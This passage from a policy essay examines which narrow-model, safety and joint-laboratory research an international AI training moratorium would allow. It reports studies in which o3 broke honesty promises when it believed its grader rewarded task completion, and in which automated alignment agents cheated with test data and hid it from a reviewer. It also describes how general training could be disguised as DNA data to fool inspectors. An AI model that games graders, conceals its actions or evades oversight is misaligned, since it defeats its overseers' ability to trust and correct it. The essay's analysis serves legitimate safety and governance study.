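| GraphCast | About 10²² | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaFold | About 1.5 × 10²² | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-driving system | Usually undisclosed | Doubtful for the largest | Yes, if trained only on driving data | Yes | Yes |
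| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | No, but borderline | Yes | Yes, if all of biology is one field | Yes |
| Evo 2 | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | Yes, if all of biology is one field | Yes |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.4 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No | No |

For runs above the limit, judging a model by both its training data and its abilities looks most workable, because inspectors can check the data before training and the abilities during and after it. A stated purpose adds little, since any applicant can supply one.

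### Robot controllers and mathematical provers

Many robot controllers now begin as general models that have learned from text and images on the internet. A robot told to "pick up the extinct animal" has to know that this means the toy dinosaur. Google DeepMind built one version of its RT-2 controller without this general training, and that version performed very poorly.

General language training accounted for about nine tenths of the compute used to train OpenVLA, an open-weight robot controller from 2024, leaving aside the parts that process images. Its language component is Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, using about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. The robot training took about 21,500 hours on A100 chips, or roughly 10²² FLOP if the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed.

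OpenVLA's total training compute would fall well under the MIRI agreement's limit. Developers could also adapt a larger, older model, since the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is ten times what OpenVLA's robot training used. But they would lose the improvements that each new generation of general models brings.

Some mathematical provers need no general training. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry learned only from 100 million artificial proofs and solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it could only do geometry. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 covers much more of mathematics and writes proofs that a computer can check. Its largest version builds on DeepSeek-V3, whose general training took more than three times the limit. Under the agreement, mathematicians could keep refining provers based on DeepSeek-V3, but nobody could train a stronger general model to replace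 it.

In other fields, adapting a general model takes very little compute. *EvoMD-LLM* (2026) describes a model that forecasts how the molecules in a simulated chemical reaction change over time. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, in about two and a half hours, using less than 16 gigabytes of memory. Even an H100 at full speed would perform only about 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time, about a thousandth of the approval threshold. Chemists could make thousands of such models without approval, provided the old general models stay available.

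General training may help because some narrow skills depend on simpler ones that a narrow dataset leaves out. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this on an artificial problem by training small networks to determine whether the number of ones among 16 selected digits was odd or even. When the training also included four easier versions, each using four of the digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the full problem. When it included only the full problem, none of the 40 did, even after 2 billion examples.

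Michaud and colleagues call the problem contrived and note that a self-driving car does not need to learn from a broad collection of text. But if the effect is common in real fields, a rule allowing only narrow data would sometimes forbid the most efficient way to build a narrow model.

### Narrow models can be dangerous

A biological model can help somebody make a pathogen even if it has no dangerous general abilities. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* used Evo 1, the predecessor of Evo 2, to design new genes that work. Training Evo 1 took 1.26 × 10²² FLOP, and a later version with 50% more training would have taken about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, about a fiftieth of the MIRI limit. *From prompts to genomes* reports that genome language models have produced viable new bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. It cautions that a plausible DNA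 sequence is not enough to make a working organism, because a genome also has to replicate and, in a virus, fit inside its shell.

Evo 2's developers excluded all viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, from its training data. The model predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses no better than chance, and its attempts to generate human viral proteins were essentially random. The developers warn that fine-tuning, which is further training for a specific task, might undo this protection. Fine-tuning the largest Evo 2 model on up to about 41 billion DNA letters would use less than 10²² FLOP, so it would need no approval under the MIRI agreement.

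A moratorium aimed at general ability does not address this danger. It would cover Evo 2 because of its size but miss smaller models trained on more dangerous data. Even the old US reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have missed Evo 1. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that if a developer or a state keeps a model's training data secret, outsiders cannot easily judge what the model might do. Controls on biological models would therefore have to depend on the data and on tests for dangerous abilities, whatever the size of the training run. An authority could at least apply such controls to the largest models when it decides on their exemptions.

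### How far narrow models could advance science

Aguirre makes the most optimistic case for narrow AI. *Keep the Future Human* argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of these can still be very useful, and the essay claims that "Tool AI can yield (almost) everything humanity wants, without AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Aguirre argues that people can find a way to score performance on nearly any well-defined task, then train a narrow system to beat humans at it. If a cap on computing stopped companies from making models bigger, they would put their money into smaller, more specialised ones.

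Scher and colleagues claim less for narrow AI, though their draft encourages specialised work in fields such as drug discovery, materials and climate modelling.

AlphaFold is the best evidence for what narrow models can do. It used under 2 percent of the MIRI limit, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Even within biology, a specialised model can outperform a broader one. *Beyond the Black Box* compared several programs on 39 variants of a gene involved in an inherited disease of the blood vessels. Each program's score was the chance that it would rate a random harmful variant as worse than a random harmless one. AlphaMissense, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, scored 0.935, while the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a broader model, scored 0.708. The comparison included only 11 harmless variants, so the gap could be partly luck. On a larger set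 of 309 variants, Evo 2 scored 0.797.

Michaud and colleagues observe that the best system in any particular field today is a general one, and mathematics shows how quickly general systems can overtake specialised ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised provers reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and the provers needed up to three days for some of them. A year later, a version of the company's general-purpose Gemini model reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language, within the four and a half hours that students get. General-purpose models now also produce the leading results in mathematical research.

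General models took the lead in writing proofs, which weakens Aguirre's argument because few tasks have a clearer score. A computer can check every step of a proof. The argument is stronger for predicting protein shapes or the weather, where the answer depends on patterns in one kind of data. It is weaker for choosing a research question or connecting results from different fields, because nobody has a good way to score those tasks.

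Size also matters in protein research. Latent Space's *ESM* reports that the ESM models learned about structure and function without being taught directly, and that this ability grew predictably with computing power. A size limit would therefore hold back even some models that everybody agrees are narrow. This is a reason to exempt large protein models, but that exemption would not help sciences that depend on general models.

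### Research on specific applications

The MIRI agreement restricts narrow research less than its predecessor, a draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Article VIII of the draft restricts improvements to the methods behind frontier models if they would make models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop or use. Article II defines these methods broadly enough to include model designs, training algorithms and data selection. Article VIII also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, and it makes no exception for medicine or any other application.

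The MIRI agreement, by contrast, permits research on specific applications as long as it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities". A biologist who finds a better way to train protein models is much less likely to break the rules under this wording.

Some research is hard to classify under either text. The Evo 2 team used a new model design, StripedHyena 2, which trains up to three times as fast as a standard design on very long sequences. They used it for biology, but the design isn't obviously limited to DNA. The book's treaty would probably restrict the work if the design also suited frontier models. The MIRI agreement might permit the research, but the design would have to be added to the approved list before anyone could use it in a large training run.

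The newer draft also counts "scientific discovery" as a specific application, although a model that could make discoveries in every science would be very general. Scher and colleagues suggest placing auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. Those auditors would have to judge many of these projects without a definition of general cognitive capabilities.

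### General models presented as narrow ones

The exemption for a protein model at three times the limit would be valuable to misuse, since DeepSeek-V3 took only slightly more computing than that. A company could mix ordinary text into the protein data, or start from a general model and describe the run as an adaptation to biology. If nobody noticed, the company would have a new general model near the frontier of mid-2025, or a stronger one if methods had improved.

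Inspectors would start with the data. Evo 2 reads DNA one character at a time, in the same format that computers use for text, so the presence of biological software would be weak evidence that a company is training on DNA. A company could disguise English as DNA, because a sequence of four DNA letters can encode any character on a standard keyboard. Comparing random samples with DNA from known organisms would help expose this, since most real sequences would show a resemblance and disguised text would not. The check would be weaker for a company with a large private collection of new sequences, which inspectors could not look up.

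Inspectors could also test a finished model by measuring how well it predicts ordinary text, which a model trained only on DNA should do badly. Brixi and colleagues used the same kind of test to confirm that Evo 2 had learned little about the viruses excluded from its training data. But a model trained on disguised text might also do badly unless the inspectors knew how the text was disguised.

A better test would measure how fast the model learns. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers can game any test of a task they know in advance, and that the real sign of broad ability is learning to solve new problems. Inspectors could briefly train the suspect model on unrelated tasks, such as answering questions about history or correcting computer programs. They would give the same training to a model of the same design trained only on verified biological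 data. If the suspect model learned several of the tasks much faster, it had probably already received general training.

In a small experiment along these lines, Michaud and colleagues removed neurons from small networks to keep one skill and delete another, then retrained the networks for 1,000 steps, too few to learn a skill from scratch. The networks often regained part of the deleted skill, which showed that it had survived the removal. A training penalty that shuts down unneeded connections removed the skill much more reliably. A developer who claims to have cut a general model down to a narrow one should therefore have to pass a retraining test as well.

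These tests would flag almost every robot controller and theorem prover that starts from a general model, even when the developer is honest. An exemption for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP could avoid this problem by requiring them to start from random parameters. Adaptations of old models would then stay under the ordinary post-training limit.

Drafters would also need a rule for combined systems. *Genolator enables protein function interpretation using a multimodal large language model* describes software that passes Evo 2's summaries of a gene to a language model, which answers questions about the gene in plain English. If the language model existed before the ban, connecting the two adds no new general model. But a company could use a biology exemption to retrain the language model along with the rest of the system, so any training that changes the language model's parameters should count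 towards the limit for general models.

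## Which safety and interpretability research could continue?

Exemptions for narrow models would do little for safety researchers, because the models they worry about are general. How much a moratorium would affect their work depends on how much training the work requires. Much of it requires no training, only a finished model and access to its parameters. Other projects train a finished model a little further, and a few need a new model trained from scratch.

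### How much training the research needs

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Like testing finished models, this work mostly involves running models that are already trained. Researchers may train a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity, but this takes very little compute and doesn't change the model's parameters.

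*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two examples from Anthropic. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was taking into account the grader that scores its attempts, even when it wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes showed that the model distinguishes tasks that are easy to cheat on from tasks that are not, and that the distinction grew during training.

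Under a training ban, researchers could keep studying both models as they are. But only Anthropic has the parameters, so outsiders would need its permission or have to use open-weight models. The ban would also prevent anyone from watching such traits develop in a new frontier model.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI used small training runs to study whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for what its grader rewards rather than what its users or developers want. Ordinary tests can't show this, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then does what it learned the grader rewards, the model is aiming for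 the grader's reward.

They applied this to different stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise to be honest 87 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

The study trained each copy of o3 on only about 20 million tokens. Even if o3 used a trillion parameters for each token (OpenAI does not publish the number), training one copy would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about an eightieth of the MIRI agreement's threshold for requiring approval. The study also needed versions of o3 saved partway through training. Researchers could still use such versions after a ban began if the companies had kept them, which a treaty could require.

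Many safety studies are about this size or smaller. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports using about 153 chip-hours on A100s for all its experiments. *ThinkSafe* (2026) used two H100s, which would need almost two months at full speed to reach the approval threshold. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) allowed about half an hour on one H200 for each attempt to fix a fault in a small model.

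Research on pre-training needs more. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether the things a model reads about AI affect its behaviour. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. In test questions that offered a safe and an unsafe action, the model trained on ordinary text chose the unsafe one 45 percent of the time. When about 1 percent of the training text described AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9 percent. Each full run took

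6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) = 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

Under the MIRI agreement, Tice and colleagues would have needed approval from both American and Chinese inspectors to train their models, including one trained on stories of AI behaving badly. However, most of the benefit came from changing only the last tenth of training, which needs no approval at this scale.

Using the method on a frontier model could exceed the agreement's compute limit for post-training. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, repeating the last tenth of training with better text would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, sixty times the limit. Researchers could therefore develop the method on small models but not apply it at full scale to the models people use. The agreement's exemption clause lists safety evaluations but not safety training, so a full-scale run would have to qualify as one of the "other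 activities deemed safe".

| Work | Training FLOP | Under the MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: one attempted fix | At most 2 × 10¹⁸ | No approval needed |
| Højmark and colleagues: one fine-tuned copy | About 1.2 × 10²⁰, if o3 uses a trillion parameters | No approval needed |
| *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*: whole study | At most 1.7 × 10²⁰ | No approval needed |
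| Tice and colleagues: last tenth of training | 2 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| Tice and colleagues: one full run | 2.3 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| The last tenth for a trillion-parameter model | 6 × 10²⁴ | Illegal without an exemption |

### Safety research that makes models stronger

A size limit would thus not affect most current safety research. But the MIRI agreement also restricts research of any size that makes AI more capable, which safety research sometimes does.

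The standard example of safety research that also advances capabilities is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write answers that score well. Safety researchers worked on this method to teach systems what people want when nobody can write it down as a formula. It also turned language models that only continued a text into assistants that follow instructions, which made them far more useful and easier to sell. In the essay *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose concludes from such cases that alignment and capabilities are "almost inseparable".

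In 2026, Chen and colleagues had AI agents correct ten kinds of fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On tests of those faults, the corrected model came close to the released one after training on about 2,400 examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published alignment methods use. A method that teaches good behaviour from so few examples might teach other skills from equally few.

The overlap is only partial, though. The method that Tice and colleagues tested lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by up to 4 percentage points, so a company that wanted a stronger model would have little reason to use it.

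### Free, controlled and banned research

Article VIII of the MIRI agreement classifies research by its effects instead of its purpose, and it never mentions alignment research. Research is unrestricted unless it would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. An improvement to training methods is covered if it would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop. A division called Research Controls would sort covered research into controlled research, which may continue under monitoring, and banned research. Each country in the treaty would have a representative there, and researchers could ask the division about doubtful cases.

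The ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing banned research. Governments would have to set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, which matters particularly to safety researchers. For example, a researcher who found that a method for making a model more honest also made it much better at science would have to report the result instead of publishing it.

These rules would probably leave the study by Højmark and colleagues unrestricted, since it measures a fault and doesn't improve the model. The pre-training study might be controlled, because it changes how developers make general-purpose models. Training from human feedback could well be banned if someone invented it under the treaty. But the division would have to predict the method's effects before anyone had used it to build a useful assistant, and could easily be too strict or too lenient.

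Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. An authority could rely less on guesswork by running the same tests to look for methods that raise the scores. Tests on small models would give only a partial answer, because some improvements show their full benefit only at a larger scale.

The AI Futures Project would take the opposite approach to dual-use discoveries, publishing both training methods and alignment techniques under its Plan A. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says this would speed up safety science and expose dangerous practices. But under a fixed FLOP limit, publishing a more efficient training method would let everyone legally train a stronger model.

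### Checking what researchers do

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research but takes no position on which research to forbid. The main difficulty is that a banned experiment can be very small. Scher cites an analysis which found that developers had produced about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Confirming that an idea works at scale takes much more computing and is easier to detect.

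Safety experiments are often just as small, so inspectors could not tell the two kinds of research apart by monitoring chips and would have to look at the people and their work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, likewise considers this distinction harder to draw than the one between training and inference.

Inspectors could interview the people able to advance frontier AI about their work since the ban began, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present to prevent misconduct. This is feasible because there are few enough of them. Scher puts the number at thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. Interviews would be easy to start, but researchers can lie, and lie detectors are not reliable enough to establish whether they have.

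Full-time auditors could work inside the organisations most likely to break the rules, much as American nuclear plants have had resident government inspectors since 1978. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, though these assess risk rather than enforce a research ban. Auditors could read plans and talk to staff every day, but they would need the expertise to recognise a forbidden idea in an unfamiliar project.

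Scher rates automated checks most highly for monitoring declared organisations. One AI system could review all research code and another could read researchers' prompts, with people stepping in only when something looks wrong. These systems would have to withstand attempts to fool them, and inspectors would need proof that no code had bypassed the review. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies look most useful for detecting secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, is one precedent.

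Safety laboratories would be among the most closely monitored organisations. Scher counts an organisation as high-risk if its legitimate work resembles restricted research, and such organisations might have to register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. Belrose predicted that requiring government approval would slow safety research substantially, as it slows medical research. Scher expects automation to make reviews much faster than those for clinical trials, but acknowledges that the effects of research are inherently hard to predict. He also warns that governments could misuse the system to suppress legitimate work.

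Scher is uncertain whether countries could verify such limits. Secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially if AI systems learn to do the research without human experts, because fewer people could then be interviewed or come forward. Still, making the research a crime would deter most people. Scher informally guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

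### Would a pause starve safety research?

Belrose argues that engineers make complex systems safe by testing them, correcting them and testing again, and that a pause would break this loop. It would have limited researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Belrose adds that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general system to experiment on and worked mostly on theory, which in Belrose's judgment did little to help at best.

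People who favour a pause reply that researchers are far from understanding the models they have. *We're not ready*, another essay on pausing, said that researchers could already learn "a huge amount" about alignment by studying existing models. Scher and colleagues describe models as effectively opaque inside because nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. If so, research on existing models could continue for years, though nobody has measured how long it would take.

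The 2026 studies mostly support this reply. They needed only existing models, small training runs, or new models far below the frontier, and o3 was more than a year old when Højmark and colleagues published their results. The comparison with the years before GPT-3 is also weaker now, because a moratorium would leave researchers with much stronger systems than GPT-4. Among other things, researchers lack access to the companies' methods. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested a safety method on open-weight models and found that a little conflicting data later in training could undo its effect, but it says frontier developers probably have better versions.

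Yet the o3 study is also good evidence for Belrose's argument. How often the model broke its promise depended on what it believed about its grader, with a difference of 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late one. If training had stopped at the early version, researchers would have seen only a weak form of the fault. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow in future models. Under a moratorium, researchers could therefore study the faults models have now, but could not see which faults come next or test whether today's remedies still work on stronger models.

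Belrose has a second, more optimistic argument, which the study weakens. Belrose thinks training would almost surely find and weaken a secret plan to do harm, because developers can read and change every number in a neural network. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model whose goal is to please its grader can behave exactly like an aligned one during training. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favor the aligned model.

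In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, compares the harm from each year of delay with the gain in safety. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, a delay is worth it as long as it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks this is easy to achieve for several years but perhaps not for decades. On this view, a pause is no longer justified once research on the available models stops making progress.

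Carlsmith would therefore set safety standards that let developers move to the next level once they meet them, instead of imposing one long halt. The MIRI agreement has no such steps, although it mentions a monitored joint project as a possible condition for lifting the ban. Computing power is unlikely to limit safety research in the meantime. In Gan's modeled scenario, a company working at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power to make models more capable and 5 percent for safety, so a ban could free many times the computing power that safety research uses.

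### Could AI do the research during a pause?

Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and wants a period of restraint to allow automated alignment research as well. Scher and colleagues call relying on automated research an irresponsible gamble. They doubt that early human-level systems could solve alignment quickly, and argue that such systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, in which case nobody could trust their work.

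The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives a first indication of what existing models can do. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken belief. Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small open-weight model, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

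The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

None of this research needs a new frontier model, so the training limits would not prevent it. It does need a fault that a test can measure. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly because an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed on problems that people find hard to judge. Aligning a superintelligence is one such problem, and Scher and colleagues' doubts apply fully to it. Even on the easier problems, Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some used test data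 and concealed it from the automated reviewer.

The rules on research could be a bigger obstacle than the limits on training. A model that can invent and test alignment methods can also invent and test methods that make AI stronger, and the agents in this experiment would have worked much the same way if their scores had come from programming tests. One of Scher's options is to let chips run only models that cannot do restricted research, which would probably end automated alignment research too. Another is to monitor the models' work and stop only what is forbidden. This is closer to Anthropic's waiting period, which exempts safety research.

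The experiment already included some of the controls this would need. A monitor had to approve the exact code of each method before it ran, and a separate program scored the results. Under a moratorium, inspectors could choose the tests and control the scoring program. Otherwise, the laboratory's staff could redirect the same agents to work on a stronger model by changing the tests.

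## Should a joint international laboratory be exempt?

A training ban would keep safety researchers from studying models stronger than today's. Some proposals would therefore exempt one laboratory, run jointly by many countries, and let it train models that would be illegal anywhere else. The idea has support inside the industry. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably favour a pause if every company joined, and that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as human-level AI came close (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). Others call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a civilian project that would pool the resources of many countries and companies, perhaps across several sites, though he is not sure it is the right plan.

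### The MAGIC proposal

A joint international laboratory, or "CERN for AI", could exist without a moratorium, but *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes both. The consortium would be the only body allowed to train models above a compute limit, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested threshold. Member states would require cloud companies to block larger runs by anyone else.

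MAGIC would first experiment with models at about the level of GPT-4 and try to build equally capable ones that are provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger models. If it could not prove a model safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. Training GPT-4 took more than ten times as much compute as the proposed limit allows, so MAGIC would need the exemption even to match it with similar methods.

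Members would first receive scientific results from narrow systems, such as successors to AlphaFold, once MAGIC had checked that they were safe to release. General-purpose systems would come later, and members would share the profits. MAGIC would be more careful with its methods, because a technique that lets a small model match a large one could also make the largest models much stronger. It would vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member countries.

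To protect the parameters, MAGIC would keep its machines off the internet and divide the work so that no group of scientists saw all of it. Staff would undergo background checks and lifestyle monitoring, could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not do similar work after leaving. The site would be in a neutral country such as Singapore.

The proposal is vaguest about who would govern the consortium. The US and China could found it and other countries could join, but Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rules. They would open the moratorium to many countries but limit access to the most advanced research to a few people.

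### Other versions of the idea

The Miotti–Wasil treaty leaves its enforcement and research agency to later negotiations. The ban could end once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build and deploy very powerful systems safely. But the treaty does not exempt the agency from the ban, so the agency would have to find this evidence without building such a system. *Taking control* (2023) addresses this problem by pairing a global cap on computing with MAGIC. The treaty names information security as a possible safeguard for systems below the limit but gives no details, and it asks countries only to cooperate in good faith on sharing the benefits.

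*A Narrow Path*, a later plan from the campaign group ControlAI, also includes an international laboratory. Outside the laboratory, national regulators independent of their governments would enforce the limits and could stop training runs or dissolve companies. *Local detours on a narrow path* objects that independent regulators are not a goal of China's political system. If so, other countries would have little reason to believe that the laboratory was the only place training frontier models.

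Plan A has joint rules but no joint laboratory. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, existing companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek would train models in data centres that both the US and China audit, below a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. Everyone could use the models. Other countries would get data centres and a share of the wealth, but would only be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Companies would publish their research but not their models' parameters.

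Some proposals would give one country or bloc control. *Forethought series* describes a project modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The US would make the daily decisions and other members would have limited influence, which should make the project easier to set up and run. Belfield (2025) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the US and its allies could carry out frontier training together, while countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Either design might work for an alliance, but a moratorium needs China, which would be very unlikely to agree to stop training while an American-led project continued.

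Mid-sized economies might object to a laboratory run by the US and China for similar reasons. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) puts the US share of the world's AI computing at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5, and proposes a joint frontier project for countries with small shares. If the US and China ran the only exempt laboratory, those countries could reasonably ask for an exemption too.

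The MIRI agreement does not create a joint laboratory at the start, and mentions a globally monitored project only among the possible conditions for lifting the ban. Its broad exemption clause could allow a joint laboratory if neither the US nor China objected. *Article IV* of the earlier draft that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require approval from two thirds of the treaty's Executive Council for an exemption.

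### What the laboratory could achieve

The best argument for exempting a joint laboratory is that some faults become obvious only with further training, as the o3 study suggested. The laboratory could study such a fault in the next generation of models while everyone else stayed below the limit. It could also work more slowly than a company, because it would have no lawful competitor.

A joint laboratory might also reduce the temptation to cheat. A government that fears falling behind has less reason to train models in secret if it will receive the laboratory's benefits anyway. Hausenloy and colleagues expect these benefits to attract countries that would otherwise have no influence over AI. A government that wants an advantage over its rivals would have less incentive to comply, because a shared laboratory gives nobody an advantage. MAGIC would also withhold its most sensitive research,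 which such a government would want most.

The third argument is that a joint laboratory could help the world prepare for the end of the moratorium. Astral Codex Ten points out that New START, a nuclear arms treaty, expired in 2026 and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A moratorium might collapse too, or stop being useful if a violator kept working in secret. Plan A assumes that China could hide up to 1.5 percent of its chips and would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. The laboratory could use those years to learn how to control stronger models, but this only helps if it learns to control its models faster than it makes them dangerous.

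### Would a joint model be any safer?

Scher and colleagues consider a joint global project as one alternative to a halt. They reject it because nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI. A model that escapes human control is just as dangerous when many governments own it jointly.

MAGIC would stop whenever it could not prove that a model is safe. However, Hausenloy and colleagues concede that there is little evidence yet that safer designs work. If the laboratory required literal proof, it might never build models more capable than today's, and researchers would learn little about stronger ones. If it accepted weaker evidence, it would take the risk that Scher and colleagues want to avoid.

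Plan A relies on containment instead. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor each model and report anything suspicious to people. Development would pause at about the level of the best human experts, because these precautions would not contain a superintelligence. Containment is a more realistic standard than proof, but someone has to judge correctly how capable a model can safely become.

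### Theft

A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. A thief would need chips to run the model but could skip the training run that inspectors would look for. A stolen model would also be worth more during a moratorium than today, because everyone who obeyed the ban would have only older models.

*A short summary of AI 2040* cites this danger as a main reason not to publish parameters under Plan A. In the plan's default scenario, superintelligence comes only two months after AI that outperforms top experts, so a secret project that obtained a model at that earlier level might need very little time to reach superintelligence.

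Plan A would limit each data centre's connection so severely that sending out a model's parameters would take decades. For the trillion-parameter model, a 20-year transfer implies

1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ (6.3 × 10⁸ seconds) ≈ 25,000 bits per second

That is slower than an old dial-up modem. It might be enough for a laboratory whose staff work on site, but not for a data centre with millions of customers. The permitted speed would rise in proportion to the size of the model. MAGIC, with no connection, would be easier to defend in this respect than Plan A's commercial data centres.

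Leaks through people are harder to prevent. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. Hausenloy and colleagues nonetheless cite the project as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. A scientist can also memorise a training method, which no search at the gate will find. Plan A avoids that problem by publishing the methods, though a violator could then read them too.

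The host country might seize the laboratory. Plan A addresses this risk for data centres by putting China's new ones in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly reach them if the deal collapsed. Each owner would then destroy its own chips to keep the other from taking them. This arrangement would not suit a shared laboratory, because its owners would have to agree on when to destroy it.

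### Who would control the laboratory?

Even a safe laboratory could become too powerful. The AI Futures Project warns that if AI companies managed to align their systems, a tiny group of people could control the world's only superintelligences. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible". He wants many companies in many countries to reach the frontier, with each country regulating its own. Bostrom would instead spread ownership through companies with shareholders around the world, which he considers more practical than a CERN or an Intelsat. Shareholders would receive profits, but the companies would still need an exemption from the moratorium.

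Hausenloy and colleagues reply that frontier AI development is already concentrated in a handful of companies, with little outside control. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, Kokotajlo similarly argues that a consortium of governments, some of them democratic, is much less bad than a single dictator. One critic there doubts that China would join a body in which democracies could outvote it. Another thinks that the people carrying out such a plan could always agree to keep the power for themselves.

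The essay's main criticism is that Plan A explains how countries would see each other's computing but not how they would decide what to ban. In the scenario, a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decides. Kokotajlo accepts that a better procedure would improve the plan, but thinks that openness alone would be a large improvement.

A joint laboratory could use different rules for different decisions. Requiring both American and Chinese consent for each larger training run would cause delays, but a delay would leave the world no worse off than the ban would. A deadlock over punishing a violator would be much more dangerous. Details like these deserve more attention. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty.

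### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried to create an international monopoly on dangerous technology in 1946. A committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for atomic bombs. Countries could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors. The committee thought that inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to guess whether a country's plant was really for peaceful use. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The same reasoning favours a joint AI laboratory over a long list of exemptions, since inspectors would not have to decide whether a large training run elsewhere was really for biology.

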